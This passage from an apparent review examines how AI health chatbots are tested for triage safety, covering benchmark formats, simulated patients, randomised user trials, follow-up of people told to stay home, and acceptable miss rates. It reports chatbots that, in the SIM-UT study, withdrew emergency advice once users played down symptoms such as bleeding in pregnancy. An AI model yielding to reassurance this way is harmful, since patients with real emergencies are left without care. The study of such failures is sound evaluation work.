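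According to Pulse, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it.

### How the answer format changes the result

OpenAI's first objection has some support. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that the prompts told the chatbot to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these instructions mattered by running the same 60 vignettes through six newer models. It did not test ChatGPT Health itself,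 which was unavailable in Australia.

The researchers varied the wording of the vignette and the form of the answer. Two AI graders converted free-text answers into letters.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct or acceptable, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
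| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed between the first row and the third, but under-triage of the emergencies tripled. The free-text answers show why. For diabetic ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or there was no way to check them. The graders had to score the main recommendation on a scale with no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now". They often chose the less urgent level, even though a patient without a ketone meter who followed this advice would go straight to the emergency department.

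In an earlier experiment by the same team, the format had the opposite effect. When given one description of an asthma attack 25 times, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care, but it recommended emergency care every time it could answer in its own words. Neither format consistently produces better results. A service should test its chatbot in the format that users will see, with an urgency scale that includes "today".

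The reference standard is also disputed. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients the chatbot under-triaged. The clinician who audited a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed about the patient with asthma, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from his inhaler. Moving the asthma vignettes to the borderline group would lower the original under-triage rate to 5 of 32 answers, or 16%.

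The critique does not show that ChatGPT Health gives safe advice. Only one clinician did the audit, and the models gave new answers in each format, so their advice may have changed along with the scoring. In each of the four formats, most answers to the asthma case without test results were also rated below emergency level.

Other tests of recent models found lower rates of under-triage, with large differences between conditions and products. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 112 psychiatric vignettes. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), and 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency. They reported high confidence every time they missed an emergency. The test was easy in one respect, because the messages had a median length of 564 words and contained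 every relevant fact, more than most people in a crisis will type.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found under-triage in 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to high-risk respiratory questions, 16% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 22% of Grok 4.1's, based on 50 answers from each model. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found that six models averaged 89% accuracy on a set of cases, half of which were emergencies.

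### Triage as the facts come out

A complete vignette doesn't test whether a model notices that a fact is missing, which is one of the hardest parts of triage. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, August 2026) tested this by giving models the patient's story in up to three stages. After each stage, the model had to either ask for more information or recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care (which included same-day appointments).

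The cases come from existing medical conversations, which GPT-5.5 rewrote and human reviewers checked. In one of the paper's examples, a user says only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. The right next step is to ask a few questions, but ChatGPT began with first-aid advice and a long list of reasons to call 911. It put its questions at the end, where a dizzy person might never read them.

The researchers ran 11 models on 269 stages from 123 cases held back for testing. When the right step was to ask for information, the models did so 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The usual mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit to a professional before finding out whether the patient needed one or needed faster care.

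With that instruction, the models recognised 76% of urgent stages on average. GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of them, but recommended professional care in 56.9% of the stages where self-care or asking more questions was appropriate. Gemini Pro recommended professional care in only 14.6% of those stages, but missed 37.3% of the urgent ones. The urgent-care figures are based on only 51 stages.

Models chose the right action 73.9% of the time at the last stage of public test cases, when they had all the facts, compared with 58.4% across all stages. They were right at every stage in only 34.9% of cases. The last stage has a different mix of correct answers, which may explain some of the difference, but the results suggest that tests using complete vignettes overstate how well models would do in a conversation.

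CARE-Bench still doesn't test a real conversation, because the patient's next message is fixed in advance and may not answer the model's question, however good it is. GPT-5.5 helped to write the cases, classified the replies and was also one of the models tested. Two human reviewers checked its classification of 120 replies. One agreed with it on 95% of them and the other on 85%, and the check showed no sign that GPT-5.5 favoured OpenAI's models.

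### Simulated patients who play down their symptoms

A language model playing the patient can answer questions, change the subject and argue. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) used this method in October to test three WhatsApp chatbots: one that screens people in India for a breathing-exercise programme, one that supports teachers and parents on children's hearing in South Africa, and one that coaches women with diabetes in Kenya.

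Each simulated user combined a persona, such as a working mother who can't easily reach a clinic, with a scenario, such as a child with an ear infection who has developed a stiff neck. Local staff corrected the personas after comparing them with samples of real conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then played the user for up to ten turns, in the languages and mixtures of languages that people there use, and graded the conversations on criteria that local experts had set. The team generated more than 5,000 turns.

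The chatbots usually recognised an emergency at first but withdrew their advice when the user played down the symptoms. In one conversation, a woman who was 18 weeks pregnant reported vaginal bleeding. When she said that it had followed sex and had stopped, the Kenyan chatbot agreed that this was usually not a problem, although she had given no clinical reason to withdraw the advice. Before the developers changed its instructions and software, the chatbot maintained its advice in only two of nine scenarios of this kind. Afterwards, it did so in all nine, including one in which the user made six different excuses.

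Some of the faults lay outside the language model. In one conversation, the chatbot flagged high blood pressure after a birth as urgent, but the software closed the session when the user replied politely. In another, the chatbot asked a clinician to review the case and returned the user to the main menu. Her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, reached neither the chatbot nor a person. A test of the model alone would have missed both faults, which supports the FDA's preference for testing the finished product.

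The method is better at finding faults than at measuring how common they are. The developers repaired the chatbots and added new scenarios between rounds, so the percentages from different rounds are not comparable, and success on a scenario that prompted a repair is weak evidence of success on new ones. One repair to the South African chatbot fell short. In a case of suspected meningitis, the chatbot stopped reassuring the parent but never advised anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon. UserTrace, the company behind the method, wrote the paper with the chatbots' operators and the supplier of their platform, so all of them had an interest in showing that the testing worked.

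Another weakness is using the same model as both simulated user and grader. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests mental health conversations with simulated patients, handles this better by having clinicians rate transcripts independently and calibrating its automated judge against their consensus.

### A combined framework and a test of fixed questions

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE-Triage, a framework published in November that combines four methods. People rate a tool's output, software computes measures such as readability, a language model acts as judge, and simulations test the tool on rare or dangerous conditions. The ratings cover the clinical decision, the conversation with the patient and the summary for clinicians.

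The team tried the framework on two research tools. In the first, GPT-5.2 handled every step. The second asked mostly predefined yes-or-no questions and used a statistical model to set the urgency level, while a language model wrote the text. Clinicians rated both tools on 40 cases from US hospital records, and a separate analysis compared the tools' urgency levels with those triage nurses had recorded for 10,030 emergency visits.

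| Measure | Language model alone | Structured version |
|---|---|---|
| Same urgency level as the nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Under-triage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Over-triage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Average share of 20 repeated runs that gave the most common level | 85% | 100% |
| Clinicians' average rating, from 1 to 6 | 5.75 | 4.63 |

The structured version always repeated its answer, even when it was wrong, so a tool that a supplier advertises as perfectly consistent may still give wrong answers.

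These results don't show that rules make triage less safe. The structured version used an older language model for much of its work. Its simulated patient could answer only yes or no, and answered no about any symptom that the hospital notes didn't mention, whereas the first tool's simulated patient could say that it didn't know. The team also didn't test the design that many health services would consider first, in which a language model runs the conversation and a few fixed rules override it when the user mentions a red flag.

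The large analysis also provides little evidence on self-care, because every patient in it was later admitted to hospital and only 43 of the 10,030 were in the two least urgent of the five levels. The pure language model rated 67.1% of patients in the most urgent level too low, but almost always by a single level. A public chatbot would probably send patients in either of the top two levels to emergency care. The structured version's errors are far more worrying, because it rated 45.1% of patients in the most urgent level at least two levels too low.

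The automated parts of the framework did not agree well with clinicians. The AI judge's scores had an average correlation of only about 0.19 with theirs, though it gave the higher overall score to the same tool as clinicians did. When the researchers gave the judge clinician-written reference answers, its correlation with clinicians on whether the triage advice was appropriate rose from 0.31 to 0.73 for the structured version. This suggests that an AI judge can be useful if clinicians first write the correct answers. The readability formula gave the structured version a better score, but clinicians found the other tool clearer.

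### Varying answers, leaked cases and expired results

Most of these studies test each question once or twice. In the ChatGPT Health study, the 16 variants of the ketoacidosis vignette with test results contained the same clinical facts, yet 11 answers recommended the emergency department and five did not. The researchers did not repeat any prompt exactly, so they could not tell how much of this variation was due to the patient's other details and how much to chance. Heerschap and colleagues avoided this problem by running each of their 40 cases 20 times.

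Test cases can also end up in a model's training data. HealthBench is public, and *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes training models on 2,000 of its conversations along with their rubrics. The researchers tested those models on other conversations, but a company that trained a model this way and then reported a score on all 5,000 would be testing it partly on its own training data. Ramaswamy and colleagues published all their vignettes, so later models may have been trained on those too. Hua and colleagues put half of their test cases behind an access agreement. A health service that writes secret cases should also make sure that the supplier doesn't train on the messages sent during the test.

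Test results go out of date quickly because companies replace their models. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried in August to repeat some failed trials from March, they could not rerun six because two Grok models were no longer available through the service they had used. GPT-4o became unavailable during the SAFE-Triage study, so the team finished with a different model.

A newer model is not always safer. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of four families. The newer Gemini Pro was 25 points more accurate overall, but its sensitivity to emergencies was 3.6 points lower. The newer Claude Sonnet was 5.4 points less accurate overall but 7.1 points more sensitive to emergencies. These differences amount to a few cases each, but they are a reason to repeat the emergency tests after changing models, even if the supplier reports that the new one is better.

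### What a study should report

CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Researchers use it to report which model and version they tested, when and how they queried it, what prompts they used, and how they defined and judged a good answer. *EvidenceAgentBench* follows both CHART and TRIPOD-LLM, a broader guideline for health research on language models. Ramaswamy and colleagues and Weilnhammer and colleagues also used TRIPOD-LLM. A health service could require a completed CHART checklist with any study a supplier submits, which would show, for example, whether the supplier had tested last year's model or allowed it to answer only with multiple-choice letters. CHART sets no minimum result, and researchers can complete it in full even if their study design is weak.

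The table compares the main tests with the older symptom-checker studies on features that matter for a launch decision.

| Test | Urgency levels reported separately | Source of the correct answer | Lay input | Repeated runs | Deployed product tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom-checker vignette studies | Usually | Usually physicians | Rarely; researchers mostly enter the cases | Rarely; some use several testers | Yes |
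| HealthBench | No | Physicians' criteria, applied by an AI grader | Mostly generated conversations | Not in the standard score | Usually not; later applied to Google's AI Overviews |
| ChatGPT Health study | Yes | Three physicians using guidelines | No; clinicians wrote the cases | No; 16 variants, once each | Yes |
| CARE-Bench | Yes | Clinicians' original replies, adapted by AI and checked by reviewers | Rewritten from real exchanges | No | No |
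| SIM-UT | No; pass or fail on each criterion | Local experts' criteria, mostly applied by an AI grader | Simulated, based on real users | Several rounds, with repairs in between | Yes |
| SAFE-Triage | Yes | Nurses' recorded levels and clinicians' ratings | Simulated | Yes, 20 per case | No; two research tools |

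## Tests with real users

A patient at home may leave out the symptom that matters most, misread the reply or ignore it, so a tool can do well on written cases and still fail the people who use it.

### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports the clearest evidence of this gap, from a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

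Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each contained some irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to mention.

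The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The team collected 600 answers from each group.

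The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no member of the public involved:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while chatting with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

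People who used these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing the level of care but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

The large fall from about 95% to below 35% was in diagnosis. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing the right level of care matters more for a triage tool. Accuracy on that task fell less, from an average of 56.3% to about 43%, but the models on their own were already wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

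Tests of the models alone would still have misled a health service. GPT-4o scored 64.7% alone, which looks much better than how people do with a search engine, but people who used it chose no better than people who didn't. Exam questions were an even poorer guide. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of participants using it got the matching scenario right. Simulated patients also did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted real people's choices.

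### Where the conversations broke down

Some users never gave the model important facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

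Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this as inconsistency between similar messages, but a doctor would have asked whether the headache came on suddenly. Even without a sudden onset, a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention because it can be a sign of meningitis.

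Other information reached users but did not help them. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could answer. In one conversation, the model gave an incomplete US phone number and recommended calling Australia's emergency number.

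Participants did not always notice that the help had been poor. The GPT-4o group was more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, even though its decisions were no better. A supplier's user satisfaction data is therefore weak evidence of safety.

### Newer models and better questions

These results may not apply to current models, because the models tested date from 2024 and much better ones now exist. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a 2026 model. Two other randomised studies help, because each examines one half of the conversation.

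Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, studied how people use advice from ChatGPT and Ada, a widely used symptom checker. In March 2024 they showed each of 600 people in Germany a case written by a real patient and asked what they would do. Participants then saw the result that one of the two tools had given for the case, and answered again. The researchers had entered the cases into the tools themselves, so participants could not leave out any details.

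Correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among people who saw Ada's advice, but did not rise among those who saw ChatGPT's (54.8% before, 54.2% after). The main difference was in self-care cases. The share of these cases that people recognised rose from 13.1% to 36.9% after they saw Ada's advice, but fell from 16.3% to 8.1% after they saw ChatGPT's. People also recognised more emergencies with either tool, but judging by the percentages, each group had only about 22 participants, so chance could explain the rise.

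Participants often disregarded correct advice. In 170 cases, a participant started with the wrong answer and then saw correct advice from Ada, but the participant switched to the right answer in only 63 of those cases. More accurate advice would not help people who disregard it.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) studied how to get the facts from people with real symptoms. The researchers, who work for Google, recruited Fitbit app users in the United States and randomly assigned 13,917 of them to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini model. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four were instructed to ask more questions.

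The chatbots that asked questions were 27.6% more accurate on average. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included the one the participant later reported getting from a clinician. It made no significant difference whether the chatbot followed a standard list of medical questions or chose its own. A health service can probably get much of the missing information by making its chatbot ask for it, but the study did not test whether people got the right level of care.

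CARE-Bench showed that newer models still seldom ask for more information when they should. The same weakness contributed to the Oxford participants' poor results, so there is little reason to assume that a newer model has fixed it.

Chatbots also have less room to help than their exam scores suggest. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies. Language models chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, and laypeople without any tool did so in 47.3% to 62.4%. If a model is only 10 or 15 percentage points better than its users, losing a few facts in the conversation can erase that advantage. The margin may be wider for current models, but a supplier should have to show that it remains when real users talk to the chatbot.

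The other common objection to the Oxford experiment is that its participants were role-playing. They received £2.25 and had no pain or fear to motivate them. They also couldn't answer questions that the script didn't cover, whereas a patient can press on their stomach and say where it hurts. But they could reread a clear description of their symptoms, which real patients don't have. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Bean and colleagues see role-play as an early step and recommend increasingly realistic tests once a model does well in it. The University of Oxford (2026) compared this with the clinical trials that new medicines go through before patients can have them.

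### Studies with patients

In 2019, before ChatGPT was public, 40 emergency patients at a Rhode Island hospital entered their symptoms into Ada, a symptom checker, while they waited to see a doctor (Fraser, Cohan and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*). Neither the patients nor the doctors treating them saw the results. Three other emergency physicians later judged Ada's triage advice for the 37 patients with usable data.

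The physicians fully agreed with the advice for 23 patients and thought it safe but too cautious for nine. At least two of the three considered it unsafe for the remaining five (14%). They often disagreed about safety. At least one physician considered the advice unsafe in eight cases, but all three did in only two. In four cases Ada had attached more urgent advice to a less likely diagnosis. Counting the most urgent advice on each list would have reduced the number of unsafe recommendations from five to two without increasing over-triage.

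Most of the patients found the tool easy to use even though they felt ill, but the study could not show what they would have done with the advice. None of the five came to harm in the emergency department, where doctors were about to examine them anyway, and the team did not follow them for longer. The study also excluded the most critically ill patients, who might have been the hardest to handle safely.

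The best-known recent study tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google research system that takes a patient's history in a text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients chat with it up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston. A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and had to stop it if the patient might harm themselves or someone else, became very distressed or asked to stop, or if the conversation might cause clinical harm.

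The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 conversations. In the 98 cases where the patient then saw a clinician, AMIE's list included the final diagnosis 90% of the time, and its first suggestion was right 56% of the time. These are good results for a system that helps patients and doctors prepare for an appointment.

The AMIE results are much weaker evidence on whether the public could use such a system alone. Clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care. The team also excluded people with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Every patient had an appointment within days, and the supervisor talked to each one straight after the chat to correct any errors. AMIE did not have to decide whether a patient could safely stay at home.

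The supervisors also made remarks to three patients, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care and once to correct a date. A patient alone at home would have had nobody to ask the extra question or add the missing warning. A health service that runs a supervised pilot should therefore count every such remark as well as every stopped conversation.

The exclusions missed two patients whose pregnancy-related or mental health concerns emerged during the chat, because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they really wanted to discuss. A public chatbot will often have this problem, and pregnant women will still use it even if a rule says it is "not for pregnancy".

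In another Google trial, people prepared for a medical appointment using either a chatbot that guided them through the process or a basic version of the same model. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.8% of people who used the guided chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the others. Clinicians also rated its conversations as more comprehensive. But the clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients', so neither can replace the other. Users abandoned 42% of conversations, and the clinicians reviewed only the finished ones. In a triage tool, the people who give up may be the most unwell or the most confused.

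In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced a larger study in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The US study, conducted with the healthcare provider Included Health, will compare conversational AI with standard clinical practice. Google has since said that the study has begun, but it does not seem to have published results.

Years of public use do not produce this evidence by themselves, as England's experience shows. NHS 111 online has been available since 2017. It runs a version of the telephone line's decision software, but users answer the questions without a call handler. *Emergency department staff views of NHS 111 First* notes that many countries use online and telephone triage to steer patients away from emergency departments, with little definitive evidence that it works. The 2019 review *Digital and online symptom checkers and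 health assessment/triage services* found little evidence on whether such tools harm patients. Fraser and colleagues point out that the studies that measured safety were small or short, or covered only certain symptoms or unrepresentative groups.

### Four outcomes to measure

Advice helps a patient only if the user gives the key facts, understands the reply, acts on it, and is no worse off as a result. A test that measures only the outcome can show that people came to harm but not why. Harm also goes undetected if the test stops after the reply.

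| Study | Own symptoms | Key facts | Understanding | Action | Health afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | No | Checked in 30 conversations | Conditions that users named | Stated choice only | No |
| Kopka and colleagues | No | Researchers entered them | Not measured separately | Stated choice only | No |
| Breda and colleagues | Yes | Compared ways of asking | No | No | Diagnosis, if the user reported one |
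| Fraser and colleagues | Yes | Patients entered them | No; patients saw no advice | No | During the hospital visit only |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Yes | Clinicians rated the history | Patients' own ratings | Whether they kept the appointment | Records after eight weeks |
| Tan and colleagues | Yes | Clinicians rated the conversation | Patients' own ratings | Survey after 14 days | No |

None of these studies followed patients through all four steps after a chatbot advised them where to seek care. The AMIE study came closest, but its patients already knew where they were going for care.

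What people say they would do is weak evidence of what they will do. Someone who ticks "A&E" in an online survey does not have to find a babysitter, pay for a taxi or wait six hours. A service can ask users a day or two later what they did, and check their answers against appointment and hospital records. If many people with urgent symptoms received the right advice but did not follow it, the cause may be the wording or local bus services, neither of which would be fixed by retraining the model.

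### People told to stay at home

A chatbot's most dangerous error, wrongly telling someone to stay at home, is also the easiest to miss because there may be no record that anything went wrong. If it wrongly sends someone to A&E, a doctor sees the patient and can record that the visit was unnecessary.

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's users have an emergency. The chatbot sends 80 of them to an emergency department and tells the other 20 to look after themselves. If the service checks only the people the chatbot sent to hospital, it finds 80 emergencies and calculates a sensitivity of 100%. Suppose five of the other 20 get worse and go to hospital anyway, and the service connects their visits with the chatbot's advice. The figure becomes 80 out of 85, or 94%. The service gets the true figure of 80% only if it also finds the remaining 15, who may have recovered by luck, seen a private doctor or died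 at home. Epidemiologists call this kind of overestimate verification bias.

In a national service, even a low rate of missed emergencies can affect many people. NHS 111 received more than 1.27 million calls in September 2018, and 13.8% of them ended without a recommendation to use another service, according to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*. That is about 175,000 calls. If one in 1,000 of those callers had an emergency, the line would have missed 175 emergencies, and would have noticed very few of them without looking for them.

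Recent chatbot studies have lost most of their users before follow-up. Tan and colleagues received follow-up answers for 95 of 866 conversations, although they asked through the app just 14 days later. Of the 13,917 people who talked to SymptomAI, 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a clinician. Breda and colleagues compared these people with the rest and found only small differences in age, sex and type of illness. That is reassuring about diagnostic accuracy, but it doesn't establish whether the chatbot is safe. People who felt reassured by the chatbot and never saw a clinician had no diagnosis to report, so the study could not detect emergencies among them.

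A survey should not be the main way to find out what happened to users, because people who are in intensive care or have died cannot answer it. With suitable consent and legal authority, a public health service is better placed than most companies to link chatbot conversations to ambulance, hospital and death records. Brodeur and colleagues, for example, could establish from patient charts that two people who missed their appointments had not come to harm. Researchers need to have access to records before the study starts. Fraser and colleagues describe a Canadian study that had to exclude half of its patients because the researchers could not get the records of their visits.

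Records miss people who never sought help, so the service should also telephone a random sample of users the chatbot told to stay at home. A check after about a week should find most of the heart attacks, strokes and severe infections that the chatbot missed. Missed cancers take months to appear, so the service may have to look for them separately.

People can get worse at home even after good advice. A cold, for example, can turn into pneumonia after a reasonable recommendation to rest. Clinicians should therefore judge the advice in each case against the symptoms the person had at the time, including any the chatbot failed to ask about. A randomised comparison with the usual service also helps, because some people will deteriorate after speaking to a nurse or receptionist too.

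### Who has to take part

A public service has to work for people who rarely volunteer for studies of new technology. In the AMIE study, for example, more than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, but only 39% of participants were 50 or older. Patients needed English as their main language and had to use a laptop or desktop computer, not a phone. Even so, about 7% of those who enrolled could not finish because of problems with their devices. Supervisors told Brodeur and colleagues that older patients often took longer, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had more illnesses and medicines to describe.

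The other studies have similar gaps. The German participants had an average age of about 31. The Oxford team matched its sample to the UK population, which is better, but recruited English speakers through an online research platform. Such a sample leaves out people who cannot manage an online form, even if its ages and sexes match the census.

If people avoid a tool because it works badly for them, a study that recruits from its existing users will make it look better than it is. Such a study can also underrepresent some groups. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* surveyed 2,754 people and found that use fell with age and rose with education. By the figures in its table, 65% of respondents aged 18 to 24 had used the service, compared with 42% of those aged 45 to 54, but the exact percentages are uncertain because the article gives conflicting totals for users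 and non-users.

There is very little evidence on how safety varies between groups. None of the studies here set out to compare triage errors among disabled people, carers or people who speak little of the local language. However, Breda and colleagues repeated their test with 1,509 people from a general US survey panel. The chatbot's list of five diagnoses was right for 72.6% of them, compared with 77.7% of the Fitbit users, which suggests the results are not limited to people who own fitness trackers.

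*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model on Japanese vignettes and found that it kept under-triaging red flags, even with settings that made its answers more repeatable. The result is a warning for any service planning to launch in Japanese. An audit in one language cannot show whether the language caused the errors, because the model might have made the same ones in English. To find out, testers would have to give the model the same cases in both languages, then watch native speakers of each describe their own symptoms to it.

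A health service should recruit enough people from each of these groups to report their results separately:

- **Older people**, including those with several illnesses and long lists of medicines.
- **People with low literacy**, who may give very short answers or misread a question with two parts.
- **Speakers of other languages**, both in their own language and in the English they would use if the chatbot offered nothing else.
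- **Disabled people**, using their own screen readers, voice controls or other equipment.
- **Carers**, such as a parent describing a baby's breathing or a daughter typing for a father with dementia.

Chatbots need a separate test with carers, who report what they can see and may not know what the patient feels. A father with dementia may be unable to say that his chest hurts, so his daughter might type only that he is restless and has stopped eating. A chatbot that relies on the patient's description of pain could miss the emergency even if she answers every question correctly.

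## How accurate is accurate enough

Under England's clinical safety standards, each health service decides how many missed emergencies it will accept. It can set a limit in advance, require the chatbot to do no worse than the service it replaces or supplements, or weigh the harm of missed emergencies against that of false alarms. The same chatbot can pass under one approach and fail under another.

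### What the percentages mean for a million users

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a year and 2% of them have an emergency. The chatbot has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Sent to emergency care | Not sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| No emergency | 98,000 | 882,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 117,000 | 883,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose one million people use a chatbot that catches 95% of emergencies and wrongly sends 10% of other users to emergency care. If 2% of users have an emergency, the chatbot misses 1,000 emergencies and sends 98,000 people to emergency care needlessly. Only about one in six of the people it sends has an emergency, because users without one outnumber those with one by 49 to 1. If 0.5% of users had emergencies, the figure would be about one in 22.

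The supplier could truthfully say that 99.9% of the people its chatbot kept out of emergency care did not need to go, but a chatbot that never sent anybody there would score 98% on the same measure.

### A fixed limit on misses

The best-known fixed limits come from trauma care, where ambulance crews decide whether an injured person needs a specialist trauma centre or can go to an ordinary hospital. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) reports that US trauma systems aim to under-triage at most 5% of seriously injured patients and over-triage at most 35% of the rest. Without the over-triage limit, a crew could meet the under-triage target by taking everyone to a trauma centre.

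Actual performance is much worse. A review that Newgard and colleagues cite found under-triage of 14% to 34% and over-triage of 12% to 31%. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* (Fuller, Baird and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 trauma checklists to the ambulance records of 2,607 injured adults in England, and none reached 95% sensitivity. The most sensitive checklist caught 72% of serious injuries and wrongly flagged 24% of the other patients. Paramedics' own judgement, which the study left out, might improve on these results.

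Sensitivity also depended on the type of injury. Among the best checklists, it reached 93% for penetrating injuries such as stab wounds, but only 71% for blunt injuries such as those from falls. A chatbot supplier could likewise meet a fixed limit by testing its product on obvious emergencies, so the limit means little unless the health service also specifies the test cases.

The 5% figure is largely a convention. There is good evidence that misses matter. Newgard and colleagues cite a study in which seriously injured adults were 20% less likely to die in hospital if a top-level trauma centre treated them. But that doesn't show why the limit should be 5% instead of 3% or 10%. The American College of Surgeons accepted under-triage of up to 10% and over-triage of up to 50% in 2006, then revised its limits in 2014, according to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published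 for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*. The Dutch limit for under-triage is 10%, twice the American one. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* adds that no inclusive trauma system, in which all of an area's hospitals take part, meets either limit with acceptable over-triage.

Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022) tried to derive a limit from outcomes in *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*. They simulated patients in the English trauma system and compared the lifetime costs and benefits of nine combinations of sensitivity and specificity. NICE usually accepts a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of life in full health. The most cost-effective combination caught only 28.4% of severe injuries at the £20,000 threshold, and 87.5% at £30,000. The team concluded that cost-effective triage would initially send at least 10%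 of severely injured patients to the wrong type of hospital.

Even that conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. When the researchers assumed that moderately injured patients get a quarter of the benefit from a trauma centre that severely injured patients do, the best option at £30,000 was to send almost everybody there. Calculating a limit from outcomes is more transparent than using a conventional one, but in this case it didn't produce a stable number.

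A health service shouldn't copy any of these figures into a chatbot contract. A patient whom trauma triage misses still goes to a hospital and may transfer later, but one whom a chatbot misses may go to bed instead of seeking care. Trauma systems also keep operating when they exceed their limits, whereas a launch limit for a chatbot has to be able to stop the launch. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires trauma centres to review their over- and under-triage rates.

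For health chatbots, the closest equivalent dates from July 2026. King (2026), in *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, proposes a final test for customised language models in public health programmes:

1. A language model other than the one under test writes at least 100 questions on the programme's subject and 50 on unrelated subjects. Experts check that they are realistic.
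2. At least three experts independently mark each of the chatbot's answers as problematic or not, using a definition that the team has agreed in advance.
3. The chatbot passes if two or more experts object to no more than 5% of the answers in each set, and the experts agree with one another well enough.
4. Any single expert can send a dangerous answer for wider review, whatever the others think.

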